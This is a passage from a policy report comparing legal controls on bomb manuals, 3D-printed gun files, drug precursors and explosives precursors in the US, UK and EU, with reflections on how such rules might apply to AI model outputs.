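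Six states passed laws in 2026 on printed guns or guns without serial numbers, and some of those laws limit who can distribute the files, according to News From The States' *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*. New York made it a crime to give some people access to the files, though legislators softened the clause to protect lawful sharing, according to *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder*, a post by opponents of the law. After Colorado's governor threatened to veto a bill that banned distributing the files, the sponsors removed the ban, Coltrain reports in The Denver Post. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill, *Prohibit Three-Dimensional Printing Firearms & Components*, describes a compromise clause that would have applied only to files distributed for an unlawful activity, with an exception for gunsmithing courses. That clause would have based Colorado's rule less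 on what the files contain and more on why they are distributed.

### Bomb manuals in American law

American law on bomb instructions has depended on intent from the start. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb-making information while intending or knowing that someone would use it to commit a crime. The word "knowing" was a problem because the publisher of a chemistry reference book knows in a general way that some reader may someday misuse it.

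Congress left the proposal out of its 1996 terrorism law and asked the Justice Department to study the subject. In 1997 the department reported that bomb-making information was easy to find in bookshops, in libraries and online. It advised Congress to limit any liability based on a distributor's knowledge to cases where the distributor knows that a particular recipient intends to commit a crime.

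Congress followed that advice in 1999. The law forbids teaching people to make or use explosives, other destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing information about how to do so, with the intent of furthering a federal crime of violence. It also forbids giving such help to a particular person while knowing that the person intends such a crime. Feinstein's draft had covered federal crimes in general, so the final law is narrower in that respect too. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

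The law works best when the instructions go from one person to another. In 2020 a soldier in Kansas was sentenced to 30 months in prison for giving bomb-making information to people online, including an undercover FBI agent. Public teaching is much harder to prosecute. In 2003 Rodney Coronado, an environmental activist with an arson conviction, explained to an audience in San Diego how he had made a firebomb. The government had to prove that he wanted his listeners to use the information for a violent crime, and in 2007 the jury could not reach a verdict. He later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day.

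Publishers are even harder to hold responsible. In 1997 an appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers, which few publishers would do.

### Britain's rules

Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 applies to readers as well as publishers, making it a crime to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. In 2019 Parliament added viewing such material online and raised the maximum sentence from 10 to 15 years.

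Prosecutors don't have to show that the defendant had a terrorist purpose. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that the information must by its nature be of practical help to a terrorist, which excludes everyday material such as a train timetable. A defendant can escape conviction with a reasonable excuse, and since 2019 the law has listed journalism and academic research as examples. In the 2009 case, the judges rejected one prisoner's excuse that he had collected the material only to annoy the guards.

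Section 58 restricts material based on its content and lets people explain afterwards why they had it. This makes it far easier to enforce than the American law, but a researcher or a merely curious person may have to rely on a prosecutor deciding not to charge them, or defend themselves at trial.

British law made it illegal to print a gun without authority but, unless a case had a link to terrorism, not to possess the template. In 2024 the Labour MP Preet Kaur Gill introduced a bill to make possessing a blueprint an offence (UK Parliament, *Firearms (3D Printing) Bill*). According to Gill, the government announced its own measure in January 2025, with a sentence of up to five years. The Home Office said it would criminalise supplying templates and owning them "with the intention to be used for crime" (PoliticsHome, *Labour MP Welcomes Home Office Plan To Criminalise 3D Guns*).

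Parliament passed the measure in the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025. The Home Office's assessment of the Act's effects, *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025* (2026), describes new offences of possessing, importing, making, adapting, supplying or offering "articles for use in serious crime". The bill as introduced applied where the circumstances gave reason to suspect that someone would use the template in a serious crime, but the accused could argue in defence that they neither intended nor suspected this. This test falls between the two American approaches because purpose matters, but suspicious circumstances are enough to require the accused to offer a defence.

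It isn't clear whether the template offences are in force yet. After the Act passed, ministers told Parliament that the offences would apply "when commenced", according to Parallel Parliament's *Firearms*.

### How far the gun designs spread

None of these measures removed the designs from circulation. Blackman and Flores say Defense Distributed's publications in 2012–2013 and 2018 led to "millions of downloads". That is the company's own figure, and many people probably downloaded the files out of curiosity. In March 2025 an MP complained that anyone could get step-by-step guides in as little as three clicks (Parallel Parliament, *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill (Eighth sitting) Debate*, 2025).

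The designs also got much better. The single-shot Liberator could break when fired. In 2020 a designer in Germany released plans for a semi-automatic carbine, meant for people in countries where even gun parts are hard to buy. Police have since found copies on several continents, and resistance fighters in Myanmar made them after the 2021 military coup. Taking down the 2013 files could not have prevented this, because other people did the later work. They shared improvements and tested each other's designs, so a beginner could start from one that already worked.

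The evidence on crime is thinner. Rajan Basra, a researcher at King's College London, counted at least nine cases between 2019 and mid-2022 of extremists or paramilitaries in Europe and Australia making printed guns or trying to. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism, has compiled arrests worldwide and in a 2024 article described a growing problem, especially among right-wing extremists. But arrest figures rise when police start looking for printed guns or when a country makes the files illegal, even if the number of guns stays the same. They also miss everyone who was never caught.

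Few of these cases ended in deaths. The man who attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in 2019 carried several homemade weapons, some with printed parts. He killed two people, but his guns jammed repeatedly. In December 2024 a British minister told the House of Lords that law enforcement had found no viable fully printed firearms, according to Parallel Parliament's *Guns Manufactured by 3D Printers Debate* (2024). The more capable designs combine printed parts with metal ones.

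Nobody seems to have measured whether New Jersey's ban on printable-gun files reduced the number of printed guns there. Measuring this would be difficult, because the same law also banned unlicensed people from printing guns, and residents could still get the files from outside the state.

The need condition holds better for gun files than for most bomb manuals, because a printer does much of what the reader of a manual has to do by hand. Reach is poor in both cases. The substitute condition depends on the country. An American criminal can steal a factory-made gun or buy one illegally, so losing access to a file may make little difference. A would-be attacker in Britain has fewer alternatives, so a file ban could do more good there if it kept people from the files.

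### Intent or content for AI answers?

The American bomb law would work poorly against a company that hosts a model, because the model has no intent that the law recognises and the company usually knows nothing about a particular user's plans. Prosecutors might have a case if a user announced a planned attack and staff saw the warning and let the model keep helping. But a user who lied about the reason for a question would get the same help, and the company would have committed no crime. An intent rule works much better against a person who passes a model's instructions to someone they know is planning an attack, because it doesn't matter who or what wrote the instructions.

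A content rule is closer to what AI developers already do when they train models to refuse certain subjects regardless of who asks. It would also restrict access more effectively than a ban on gun files, because a hosted model produces each answer on request and the provider can stop supplying an answer without recalling old copies. This advantage disappears with an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, just as Wilson could not recall his gun files after the State Department's letter.

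The hard part would be defining the prohibited content. New Jersey's law survived the vagueness challenge because it concerns a narrow class of files with one identifiable function. Dangerous advice is harder to identify, because a harmful answer about chemistry can look much like a harmless one, and a person can spread a project over many innocent-looking questions. A law would probably have to specify a few subjects and how much detail is too much. The standard in Section 58, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, would be too broad for a chatbot. A court can spend days deciding whether someone had a good excuse, but a model has to answer in seconds and cannot check what the user tells it.

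American courts might also protect some AI outputs more than others. If they followed Krause's factors, an explanation in ordinary English would have a strong claim to protection, because it communicates information to a person. A ready-to-print gun file would have a weaker claim, and a stream of commands from an AI agent to a printer would have almost none. Legislators would then have the most freedom to restrict outputs where the model does the work itself and the user needs the least skill. No court seems to have applied the factors to AI output, and courts have not settled whether such output counts as anyone's speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to hold that a chatbot's answers were speech.

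Britain has created a power to regulate chatbot services rather than individual answers. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a government factsheet, says ministers can now bring unregulated chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Providers would have to reduce the risk that people use their services to commit certain serious offences, which already include the Section 58 offence. A provider could meet such a duty with refusals, monitoring and account bans, and a single bad answer would not automatically make it criminally liable. This approach suits hosted models better than either kind of publishing ban, and intent rules could still be used against users who mean harm. It would do little about models that people run on their own computers.

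## Controls on ingredients: what drug precursor rules achieved

Someone with complete instructions, whether from an old manual or from a model on their own computer, still has to get the ingredients. Controlling an ingredient that nearly every producer must buy can work even when the recipe is public, because producers who run out have to buy more.

Recipes for methamphetamine have been in print for decades, but for much of that time its makers depended on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Since 1989 the United States and other countries have repeatedly restricted those precursors, along with chemicals used to process heroin and cocaine.

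A producer who loses access to a precursor can leave the business, switch to another method or chemical, or smuggle or steal the original (Giommoni 2024, *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*). Finding a new source or method takes time, so the supply of the drug falls for a while. Dealers raise the price or dilute the drug, people use less, and fewer of them end up in hospital.

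### Two suppliers in 1995

In mid-1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) tracked the drug's price and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests before and after the closures, mostly in California.

The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50% and treatment admissions by 35%. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, so a general shift in drug use or hospital record-keeping probably doesn't explain these declines.

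The price returned to normal within four months, but purity, arrests and both kinds of admissions approached their old levels only within about 18 months. If hospital admissions fell by half and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the closures prevented roughly four and a half months' worth of admissions at the old rate. That is a large benefit from action against two companies, though anyone who measured only the price would have concluded that the effect lasted four months.

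Felony arrests for methamphetamine fell by half, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The closures therefore improved public health much more than public safety.

The closures may not have caused the whole decline. A federal law tightening the rules on ephedrine took effect months later, in August 1995. Studies of that law credit it with a 48% fall in California's hospital admissions and a 51% fall in arrests, almost the same as the falls that Dobkin and Nicosia attribute to the closures. Researchers have probably attributed the same declines to two different causes. Whichever measure was responsible, cutting off the precursor disrupted the market.

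### Limits on cold medicines

Small American methamphetamine laboratories, often in kitchens and garages, got their precursor from cold tablets, so legislators turned to regulating the shops that sold them. Dozens of states passed laws between 2004 and 2006, and a federal law followed in 2006. The rules varied, but they typically put the tablets behind the counter, limited how much a customer could buy, and required identification and a signature in a logbook.

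The number of small laboratories fell quickly. In 2005 the Drug Enforcement Administration told Congress that police in Oklahoma had seized 51% fewer laboratories in the first 12 months of that state's law. Oregon's seizures were down about 42% after four months. These figures only compare seizures before and after the laws, and laboratory numbers might have changed anyway. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) made a better comparison, using states that acted at different times, and estimated that the laws reduced the number of laboratories operating in a state by 36%.

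Methamphetamine itself remained just as available. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg found no change in its use, price or related arrests, according to Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray's systematic review, *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025). In Oklahoma, where laboratory seizures had halved, a hospital study found more positive tests for the drug after the law.

Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription. Oregon's 2006 rule had no measurable effect on the number of laboratories, probably because few were left after the earlier limits. One study estimated that Mississippi's 2010 rule reduced laboratory seizures by 50%, and another estimated 77%. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, who produced the higher estimate, compared Mississippi with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the law. They found no effect on the drug's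 price and concluded that production may move out of state.

Even if drug use does not fall, having fewer small laboratories is worthwhile because it means fewer fires, fewer burned cooks and fewer children living among toxic waste.

Imports explain much of the gap. Freylejer and Orr (2023), whose results the review summarises, estimated that the restrictions raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%. Buyers turned to the Mexican product, whose market share rose from around 60% to between 75% and 85% near the border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas farthest away. This switch to imports made the price effect 62% to 83% smaller than it would have been without it.

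Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, judge that precursor control was probably cost-effective at first but that producers weakened it in the long run by adapting. The burden on lawful buyers doesn't shrink in the same way, since people with colds still have to show identification to buy some cold medicines. A rule that was worthwhile in its second year may therefore not be in its tenth.

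### Where production went

Mexico limited imports of pseudoephedrine from late 2005 and banned it for most purposes in 2008. According to the US Department of Justice, methamphetamine production in Mexico declined in 2007 and early 2008, and the drug became harder to find in the United States. By late 2008, trafficking organisations had adapted by smuggling the restricted chemicals along new routes, importing related chemicals that the rules did not cover, and using other production methods.

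At first, the other methods produced a weaker drug, which was a benefit in itself. Giommoni suggests that weaker methamphetamine may explain why fewer people needed treatment after the 2005 restrictions even though the number of users did not change. But producers improved the new methods, and in the following decade Mexican methamphetamine became cheap and very pure.

Drug producers who switch to a new chemical may later switch back. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, reports that methamphetamine producers relied increasingly on one family of alternative precursors between 2014 and 2021. As some of those came under international control, traffickers in some countries seem to have gone back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which made up about two-thirds of the methamphetamine precursors that authorities seized in 2024. Governments had been restricting those two chemicals for 35 years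 by then, which had made them less convenient than the alternatives for a time but never unobtainable.

Displacement can also change who runs the trade, because a rule that only small producers find hard to get around gives large ones an advantage. When the Czech Republic restricted cold medicines in 2009, its methamphetamine market was made up of small home producers. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found that arrests and non-fatal poisonings did not fall, but that organised crime and foreign groups, which could bring in precursors from neighbouring countries, played an increasing role.

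### Fourteen successes and 23 failures

The review by Giommoni and colleagues is the broadest summary of this evidence. They searched 13 databases and kept 26 studies with an acceptable design from more than 11,000 results. Twenty-four of the studies track a measure such as price or hospital admissions over time and test whether it shifted when the control began. Together, the studies cover 37 interventions, of which the reviewers classed 14 as effective and 23 as ineffective.

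Success varied with the kind of control. Both company closures worked, as did five of the ten wholesale controls and seven of the 25 retail ones. Even that count overstates what the retail rules achieved, because the successful American state laws were all judged successful for reducing the number of laboratories, with no sign that they made the drug scarcer. The reviewers did not calculate an average effect because the rules, places and measures differed too much for an average to be meaningful.

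The effective interventions all removed an ingredient that producers needed and could not quickly replace. The ineffective ones targeted chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small operations, or left producers free to buy elsewhere. For example, a US federal law in October 1996 restricted some combination medicines that large producers apparently rarely used, and California's hospital admissions did not change. In October 1997 a second phase extended the restrictions to products containing pseudoephedrine, and admissions fell by 53%.

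A rule that restricts a substitute before producers start using it can be wrongly classified as ineffective. In 2005 the United States restricted mixtures containing a chemical used to make heroin, and the heroin market did not change, because producers were using the pure chemical. But they might have switched to the mixtures if the pure chemical had run short. The data will show no effect from restricting a substitute that nobody uses yet, even if the restriction later makes another control last longer.

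The effects lasted four months to about two years for methamphetamine, two to five years for heroin, and one to at least seven years for cocaine. Giommoni and colleagues think methamphetamine recovers fastest because its makers can easily change chemicals and move their laboratories. Heroin and cocaine producers have fewer alternative chemicals and cannot move as easily.

None of the studies examined in depth how strictly officials enforced the rules. A law that scared sellers into checking their customers counts the same as a law that nobody enforced, so some of the 23 failures may be due to poor enforcement. The latest of the 37 is from 2010, and more than three-quarters of the studies are American.

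### Results that may be too good

Twelve of the review's 26 studies come from a team led by James K. Cunningham (not Scott Cunningham, who co-wrote the Mississippi study). The team produced all but one of the studies on heroin and cocaine. Its main method is to model the trend in a monthly series, project it forward, and test whether the level shifts when a regulation takes effect. Most of the studies use other drugs or neighbouring states as a comparison.

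The team found large effects in some cases. A 1989 law regulating precursors was followed by a 93% rise in the price of heroin and a 40% fall in its purity. In December 2006 the United States restricted a chemical that cocaine producers had begun using as a substitute for another. The price of cocaine doubled, and the number of Americans who reported using it in the past year fell by 32%, with little or no recovery for up to eight years. The drug-policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins wrote that the work on cocaine was either the most important drug policy paper of the century or wrong.

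Giommoni raises serious doubts about the study, though he doesn't say it is wrong. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian field to an American street, yet the team found that prices reacted as soon as the regulation took effect. The team explains this by arguing that producers keep no stocks of the chemical. That would explain immediate problems in Colombian laboratories, but cocaine already on its way north should have kept American prices steady for months.

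Another possible cause was a change in Colombia's drug policy. In July 2006 the country appointed a new defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, who shifted its effort from destroying coca plants to seizing cocaine and closing laboratories. Seizures rose by 60% between 2006 and 2009. A method that looks for a break in a series can't easily separate the effects of two changes that happen within months of each other.

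The team's work also has problems with consistency. The team dated Mexico's restrictions from November 2005 in two papers, but in a third from January 2005, when Mexico had only decided to act. In its work on Canada, the team found that two rules in 2003 seemed to raise the purity of methamphetamine in the United States and a third in 2004 seemed to lower it, even though the first two covered the more important chemicals. Giommoni found no evidence of manipulation, but he wants researchers to register their methods in advance in future studies so that nobody can choose a start date after seeing the data.

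European prices are a good check on the cocaine result, because Europe also gets its cocaine from South America. If the 2006 regulation caused a shortage, prices should have risen there too.

The findings on American methamphetamine in the 1990s are much more secure, because Dobkin and Nicosia independently reached similar ones. These findings show that a precursor control can greatly reduce harm for a year or two. The claim that a control can do so for most of a decade depends on the studies most open to doubt.

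### Fentanyl and the lists

No study in the review covers fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths in recent years. China's restrictions on fentanyl production in the late 2010s displaced production to Mexico, as Dasgupta (2026) notes in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*. Mexican producers bought their precursors largely from China.

The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs controls drug precursors by voting to add named chemicals to a list, and governments then have to regulate trade in them. The commission added two fentanyl precursors in 2017, three more in 2022 and another two in 2024, as producers switched to chemicals that were not yet listed. Midgette and Reuter (2024) name the wide choice of substitute precursors as one reason why synthetic drugs are harder to control than drugs from plants.

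Producers have two main ways around a list. They can make the listed chemical themselves from an unlisted one, or they can buy a "designer precursor", a chemical created to fall outside the list that often has no lawful use. The trade in unlisted chemicals can be large. INCB (2022), the board that monitors the UN drug treaties, reported that in ten months Russia seized more than eight tons of unlisted precursors for two other synthetic drugs.

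Given all this, few people expected American overdose deaths to fall as far as they did. Deaths from all drugs peaked at 112,418 in the year to August 2023 and fell 40%, to an estimated 66,937, in the year to April 2026. Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and colleagues argue in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026) that a major disruption in the fentanyl trade explains much of the fall and was "possibly tied to Chinese government actions".

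Their case combines several indicators. The purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25% in 2023 to 11% by the end of 2024, and seizures also fell. Mentions of a fentanyl "drought" on Reddit rose sharply in mid-2023. Deaths also fell in Canada, where drug policy is very different but criminal groups get precursors from China too, which counts against explanations based on American policy alone. A separate study of people entering methadone treatment, *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*, also points to weaker street fentanyl.

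The main dispute is over timing. Vangelov and colleagues put the start of the shock in May 2023, but Dasgupta counts 45 states that had already passed their peak death rate by mid-2023, 25 of them in 2020 or 2021. A shock can't have started a decline that was already under way, but it could have made a slow decline much faster, and Dasgupta's figures put the sharpest slowdown in deaths in every region in 2024. In *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (2026), Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues tested the idea against regional data. Summarizing this and related work, Dasgupta advises against any single-cause explanation.

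Purity and deaths are also modestly correlated. Vangelov and colleagues report a correlation of 0.37, so changes in purity account for about 14% of the variation in deaths. Dasgupta told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people who use drugs had adopted protective habits, which weaken the link between supply and deaths.

Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that lower purity doesn't prove lower supply, since dealers may sell the same number of bags with less fentanyl in each. That is a fair point about availability, but the same number of weaker bags contains less fentanyl overall, which is what a precursor shortage would produce. Filter's objection to the Reddit evidence is stronger, because people who post in one forum are not a representative sample of people who use fentanyl.

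The rival explanations have problems too. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, concluded that changes in the use of naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and buprenorphine, which treats addiction, were too small to explain such a large fall. They thought two changes in the drug supply may have contributed, and could not assess another, purely epidemiological explanation. Reuter also co-wrote the supply-shock paper, so this paper does not independently confirm it.

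Even if a supply shock saved many lives, it is hard to tell which control caused it. Fortune (2026) reports that little is known about what the Chinese government did in 2023, and that Reuter accepted the paper is a bit speculative. China did not put the three precursors from the 2022 list under national control until September 2024, more than a year after deaths began to fall. If Chinese action caused the shock, it was probably through pressure on sellers rather than the formal listing of those chemicals.

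Reuter and his colleagues suspected that the decline had recently slowed because producers had found other sources. But it strengthened again between August 2025 and February 2026, according to the Buehler Center for Health Policy & Economics (2026) at Northwestern University. The center attributes this to a broader trend, not a new supply shock. A decline this long would be unusual for a precursor control alone, judging by the experience with methamphetamine.

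### When controlling an ingredient works

Controls succeeded most clearly where a few suppliers provided much of the chemical, as with the 1995 closures and Mexico's 2007 action against a pharmaceutical company that it accused of illegally importing pseudoephedrine. After the 2007 action, treatment admissions fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas. Mexico's complete ban on the chemical a year later reduced admissions there by only 15% and had no measurable effect in the United States, perhaps because producers had already lost their main source or switched to another method. Checking every pharmacy customer takes far more work than closing one large supplier and, according to most of the American evidence, achieved less.

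A control also needs to leave producers without a close substitute, at least for a while. The availability of substitutes would explain why the methamphetamine market recovered so quickly. The 2006 cocaine rule closed off a known substitute, so it could plausibly have had a larger effect than the original 1989 rule.

Sudden action probably helps, because a raid comes without warning while a new regulation usually gives buyers months to stockpile. The evidence for this is weaker, though, since the 1989 law was no surprise and still seems to have disrupted three drug markets.

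### A trade and a lone attacker

A drug market is in some ways the hardest test for an ingredient control. Producers have customers and income, so they can pay chemists, bribe officials and lose several shipments while they look for a new source. They also make the drug repeatedly, so a group that finds a working method can use it for years, and others will copy it.

Someone planning a single attack has none of this. They may buy the ingredients once, from sellers they don't know, with no income to cover failed attempts. If the first substitute doesn't work, they may not find out why, and each new purchase gives a seller or the police another chance to notice. A shortage that a drug market overcomes in 18 months could stop such a person completely.

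But an attacker needs very little material. Rules that apply only to wholesale quantities may never affect them, and closing a major supplier matters less to someone who can get enough from a shop. The best comparison in the drug record may therefore be the small laboratories that depended on cold tablets, not the Mexican organisations. Retail limits reduced the number of those laboratories by a third or more, although they did not affect the price of methamphetamine. Retail controls on explosives precursors therefore look more promising than the overall record of retail drug rules would suggest.

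The comparison isn't exact, because some people who gave up their small laboratories could buy imported methamphetamine instead. An attacker usually can't buy a finished weapon so easily, so controlling ingredients is more valuable against weapons. But stopping a third of would-be mass killers would still leave a great deal of danger, even though stopping a third of small drug producers clearly does some good.

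### AI advice and controls that work by list

A list of controlled chemicals protects against people who follow the usual recipe. Getting around it requires knowing which unlisted chemical to substitute and how to change the procedure. Large trafficking groups already employ people who know this, so an AI model that explained it would give them little uplift. Small producers and lone attackers mostly lack that expertise, and a model could give one person the knowledge that producers across a market gain through years of trial and error.

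Nobody seems to have published a test of this. The effect may be small, because beginners in trials of AI in biology often failed at the lab work even with good advice, and an unfamiliar method leaves more room for mistakes than a well-known one. A trained chemist with no experience of illegal production might gain more. Even a small effect would matter, because list-based controls already depend on officials adding chemicals faster than producers can replace them.

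Governments can make precursor lists harder to get around by covering whole families of related chemicals, including ones that nobody has misused yet. The UN commission did this for some amphetamine precursors in 2024. Regulators could use AI to predict which substitutes producers are likely to try. But a broader list covers more chemicals that lawful companies need, and officials will struggle to show that controlling a chemical nobody had misused did any good.

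AI developers can have a hosted model refuse to suggest replacements for a restricted ingredient, even when the replacement isn't itself restricted, because the request shows what the person is trying to do. This would provide some protection before officials list a new substitute. It would also inconvenience some honest chemists, who look for alternatives because the restrictions make those chemicals hard to buy.

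## Licences and reports of suspicious purchases: explosives precursors

American pharmacies ask for identification from people buying certain cold medicines, but they sell to almost anyone who shows it. Many countries go further with explosives precursors, which also have ordinary uses on farms, in workshops and at home. These countries' rules try to pick out the few dangerous buyers.

Controls based on knowing the buyer keep explosives precursors on sale, but require some buyers to have a licence and sellers to report suspicious purchases. A ban removes the precursors from everyone it covers, so nobody has to judge individual customers. Checking buyers takes more work per sale, but it lets more lawful users keep buying and gives the police information that a ban would not produce.

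### The European Union's rules

The EU's first precursor law, Regulation 98/2013, took effect in September 2014. It barred the public from having certain chemicals above set concentrations. Each country could make exceptions by issuing licences or, for some chemicals, by letting people buy them if they showed identification and the seller recorded the sale.

Attackers still got the chemicals they needed. A European Commission report lists five attacks between 2015 and 2019 in which terrorists used homemade explosives, including those in Paris, Brussels and Manchester. After the Paris and Brussels attacks, the Commission said precursors were still too easy to obtain.

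The replacement, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), has applied since February 2021. It divides precursors into restricted and reportable classes. Members of the public may not buy, possess or use a restricted precursor above a set concentration unless their country offers licences and gives them one. No licence is available above a second, higher limit. Anyone may buy a reportable precursor, but sellers have to watch for suspicious purchases. The regulation dropped the option of selling to anyone who showed identification, and EUbusiness notes that it moved two more chemicals into the restricted class.

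Before granting a licence, officials have to consider why the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether they have a criminal record. A licence lasts up to three years. Businesses and farmers don't need one, but the seller has to ask who they are, what their trade is and what they want the chemical for, and keep the answers for 18 months.

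The duty to report covers both classes. A seller with reasonable grounds for suspicion, such as a customer who cannot give a plausible use, has 24 hours to tell a national contact point that operates day and night. A shop that turns a suspicious customer away must still report the attempt. Companies also have 24 hours to report significant losses and thefts.

Online marketplaces, which host other people's offers, must inform their sellers about the rules, help them check buyers, and have procedures for detecting and reporting suspicious transactions. The regulation does not require marketplaces to monitor everything their users post.

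The European Union's *Article 21 Evaluation* clause required the Commission to evaluate the regulation and report the results by 2 February 2026. The Commission had already promised, in *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), to propose a revision of the regulation in 2026. It isn't clear whether the Commission has met either commitment.

### Britain's single licence

Members of the public in Britain need a Home Office licence to buy, import, possess or use a restricted precursor. Applicants must disclose criminal convictions and some health conditions. An EU country can effectively ban private use by not offering licences, whereas a British hobbyist can always apply for one.

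Britain considered treating some chemicals more strictly than others but settled on licensing alone because industry wanted a simple system, according to *Assessing Possible Control Strategies*, a chapter of a 2018 report by the US National Academies. British officials also use "mystery shopping", in which someone posing as an ordinary customer tries to buy a restricted product and then tells the retailer how its staff did. In October 2023 Britain moved closer to the EU rules by requiring online marketplaces to report suspicious purchases.

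### An American rule that never arrived

The United States has no comparable national system for retail sales. In April 1995 a bomb made largely from fertiliser killed 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City. Congress did not order controls on that fertiliser until the 2008 appropriations act, passed more than 12 years later.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's page *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* describes the rule that the Department of Homeland Security proposed in August 2011. Buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate would have to register, and the government would check them against its terrorist watchlist. Sellers could sell only to people with a registration number and photo identification, and would have to report thefts and losses and keep records for two years.

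The Department of Homeland Security has not finished the rule. Its *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) listed the rule under "long-term actions" in September 2025, 14 years after the proposal and 30 years after the bombing.

The rule covers only one chemical, which is one reason for hesitation. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) argues that such a rule can't do enough, because terrorists have switched ingredients before. When the authorities in Northern Ireland restricted particular chemicals, the Provisional IRA changed its methods and did as much damage as before.

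A second American programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, did operate, from 2007 to 2023. It required sites with dangerous chemicals to meet security standards, and by 2023 it covered about 3,200 high-risk sites, 7% of the country's chemical facilities. It was mainly meant to prevent theft and sabotage, so it checked the people who worked near the chemicals but not the customers who bought them.

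The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that it was still lapsed, and Congress does not seem to have restored it since. Facilities now decide for themselves how much security they need, and they can't check their staff against the terrorist watchlist because only the government has access to it.

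The government had checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or roughly one in 38,000. The checks cost the agency about $500,000 a year for eight years, or about $300,000 per match, excluding employers' costs. Whether that was good value depends on what those 13 people would have done. Being on the list does not show that someone was planning an attack, and the figures leave out anyone the checks deterred.

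The agency never assessed the effects of the lapse, which could have shown what the programme achieved. When inspections stopped, the agency lost its main way of seeing whether security had got worse. It also no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that auditors can use. The number of staff working directly on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in one year. GAO recommended giving companies a voluntary way to have staff checked, but the department disagreed, pointing out that it no longer had the legal framework.

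### Ban, licence or registry?

The National Academies committee compared three restrictions that the United States could place on retail sales to the public: a ban, a licence, and a registry that buyers sign after showing identification. The committee ranked them on several benefits and drawbacks, and the table gives some of the rankings, with 1 as the best.

| | Ban | Licence | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
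| Keeping chemicals from attackers | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tracking and connecting suspicious purchases | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost to government of running it | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Demands on police | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Lawful uses lost | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Extra time per sale | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A ban gives officials the least information because it leaves the fewest sales to learn from. A registry records the most sales, but the committee expected licensing to be more useful because officials would know more about each buyer. Licensing is also the only option with a background check, which might reveal a dangerous person.

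The committee reached these rankings by reasoning, without data to estimate dollar costs or attacks prevented. The rankings also don't show how much better one option is than the next. The committee found no best option and asked the Department of Homeland Security for a fuller analysis.

It also considered a fourth approach, with more training for shop staff, more inspections and more reporting, but no new restrictions. It thought this alone could bring some improvement. It left warning labels out of every option because a label saying that a product could be used in a bomb might give people the idea.

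All three restrictions exempt business buyers who can show that they are genuine. The committee did this to avoid disrupting trade, but someone who passes as a business therefore avoids the strictest checks. Online sales are another weakness, since there is usually no shop assistant who might notice a nervous customer. According to the National Academies' *New Report Calls for Greater Oversight of Precursor Chemicals* (2017), the evidence suggested that a terrorist could buy enough material legally from retailers.

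Even a perfect system of licences and reports would leave people other ways to get explosives. The committee noted that a substantial majority of recorded explosives incidents in the United States involved commercial rather than homemade explosive materials. The need condition is therefore weaker there than the large precursor bombings suggest.

### Plots that sellers reported

In early 2011 a chemical supplier in North Carolina became suspicious of an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas, and told the FBI. The freight company handling the delivery separately contacted the police. Agents found that he had been researching targets, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison.

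No European-style law required those reports, so the case supports the committee's view that training and voluntary reporting can work. But sellers can also miss purchases, as Aldawsari had bought other ingredients a few weeks earlier without prompting a report. Even so, if each purchase independently had a 30% chance of being reported, three purchases would have a 66% chance of producing at least one report.

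It can be hard to tell whether a report stopped an attack. In 2015 staff at a hardware shop near Frankfurt reported a couple who had bought a suspicious quantity of a chemical and given a false name. Police found a pipe bomb and weapons at their home, and a nearby cycling race was cancelled. A court convicted the husband of explosives and weapons offences but could not establish that he had planned an attack. Analysts might therefore disagree about whether to count the case as a foiled bombing or as an arrest for illegal possession.

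### Attackers who got through

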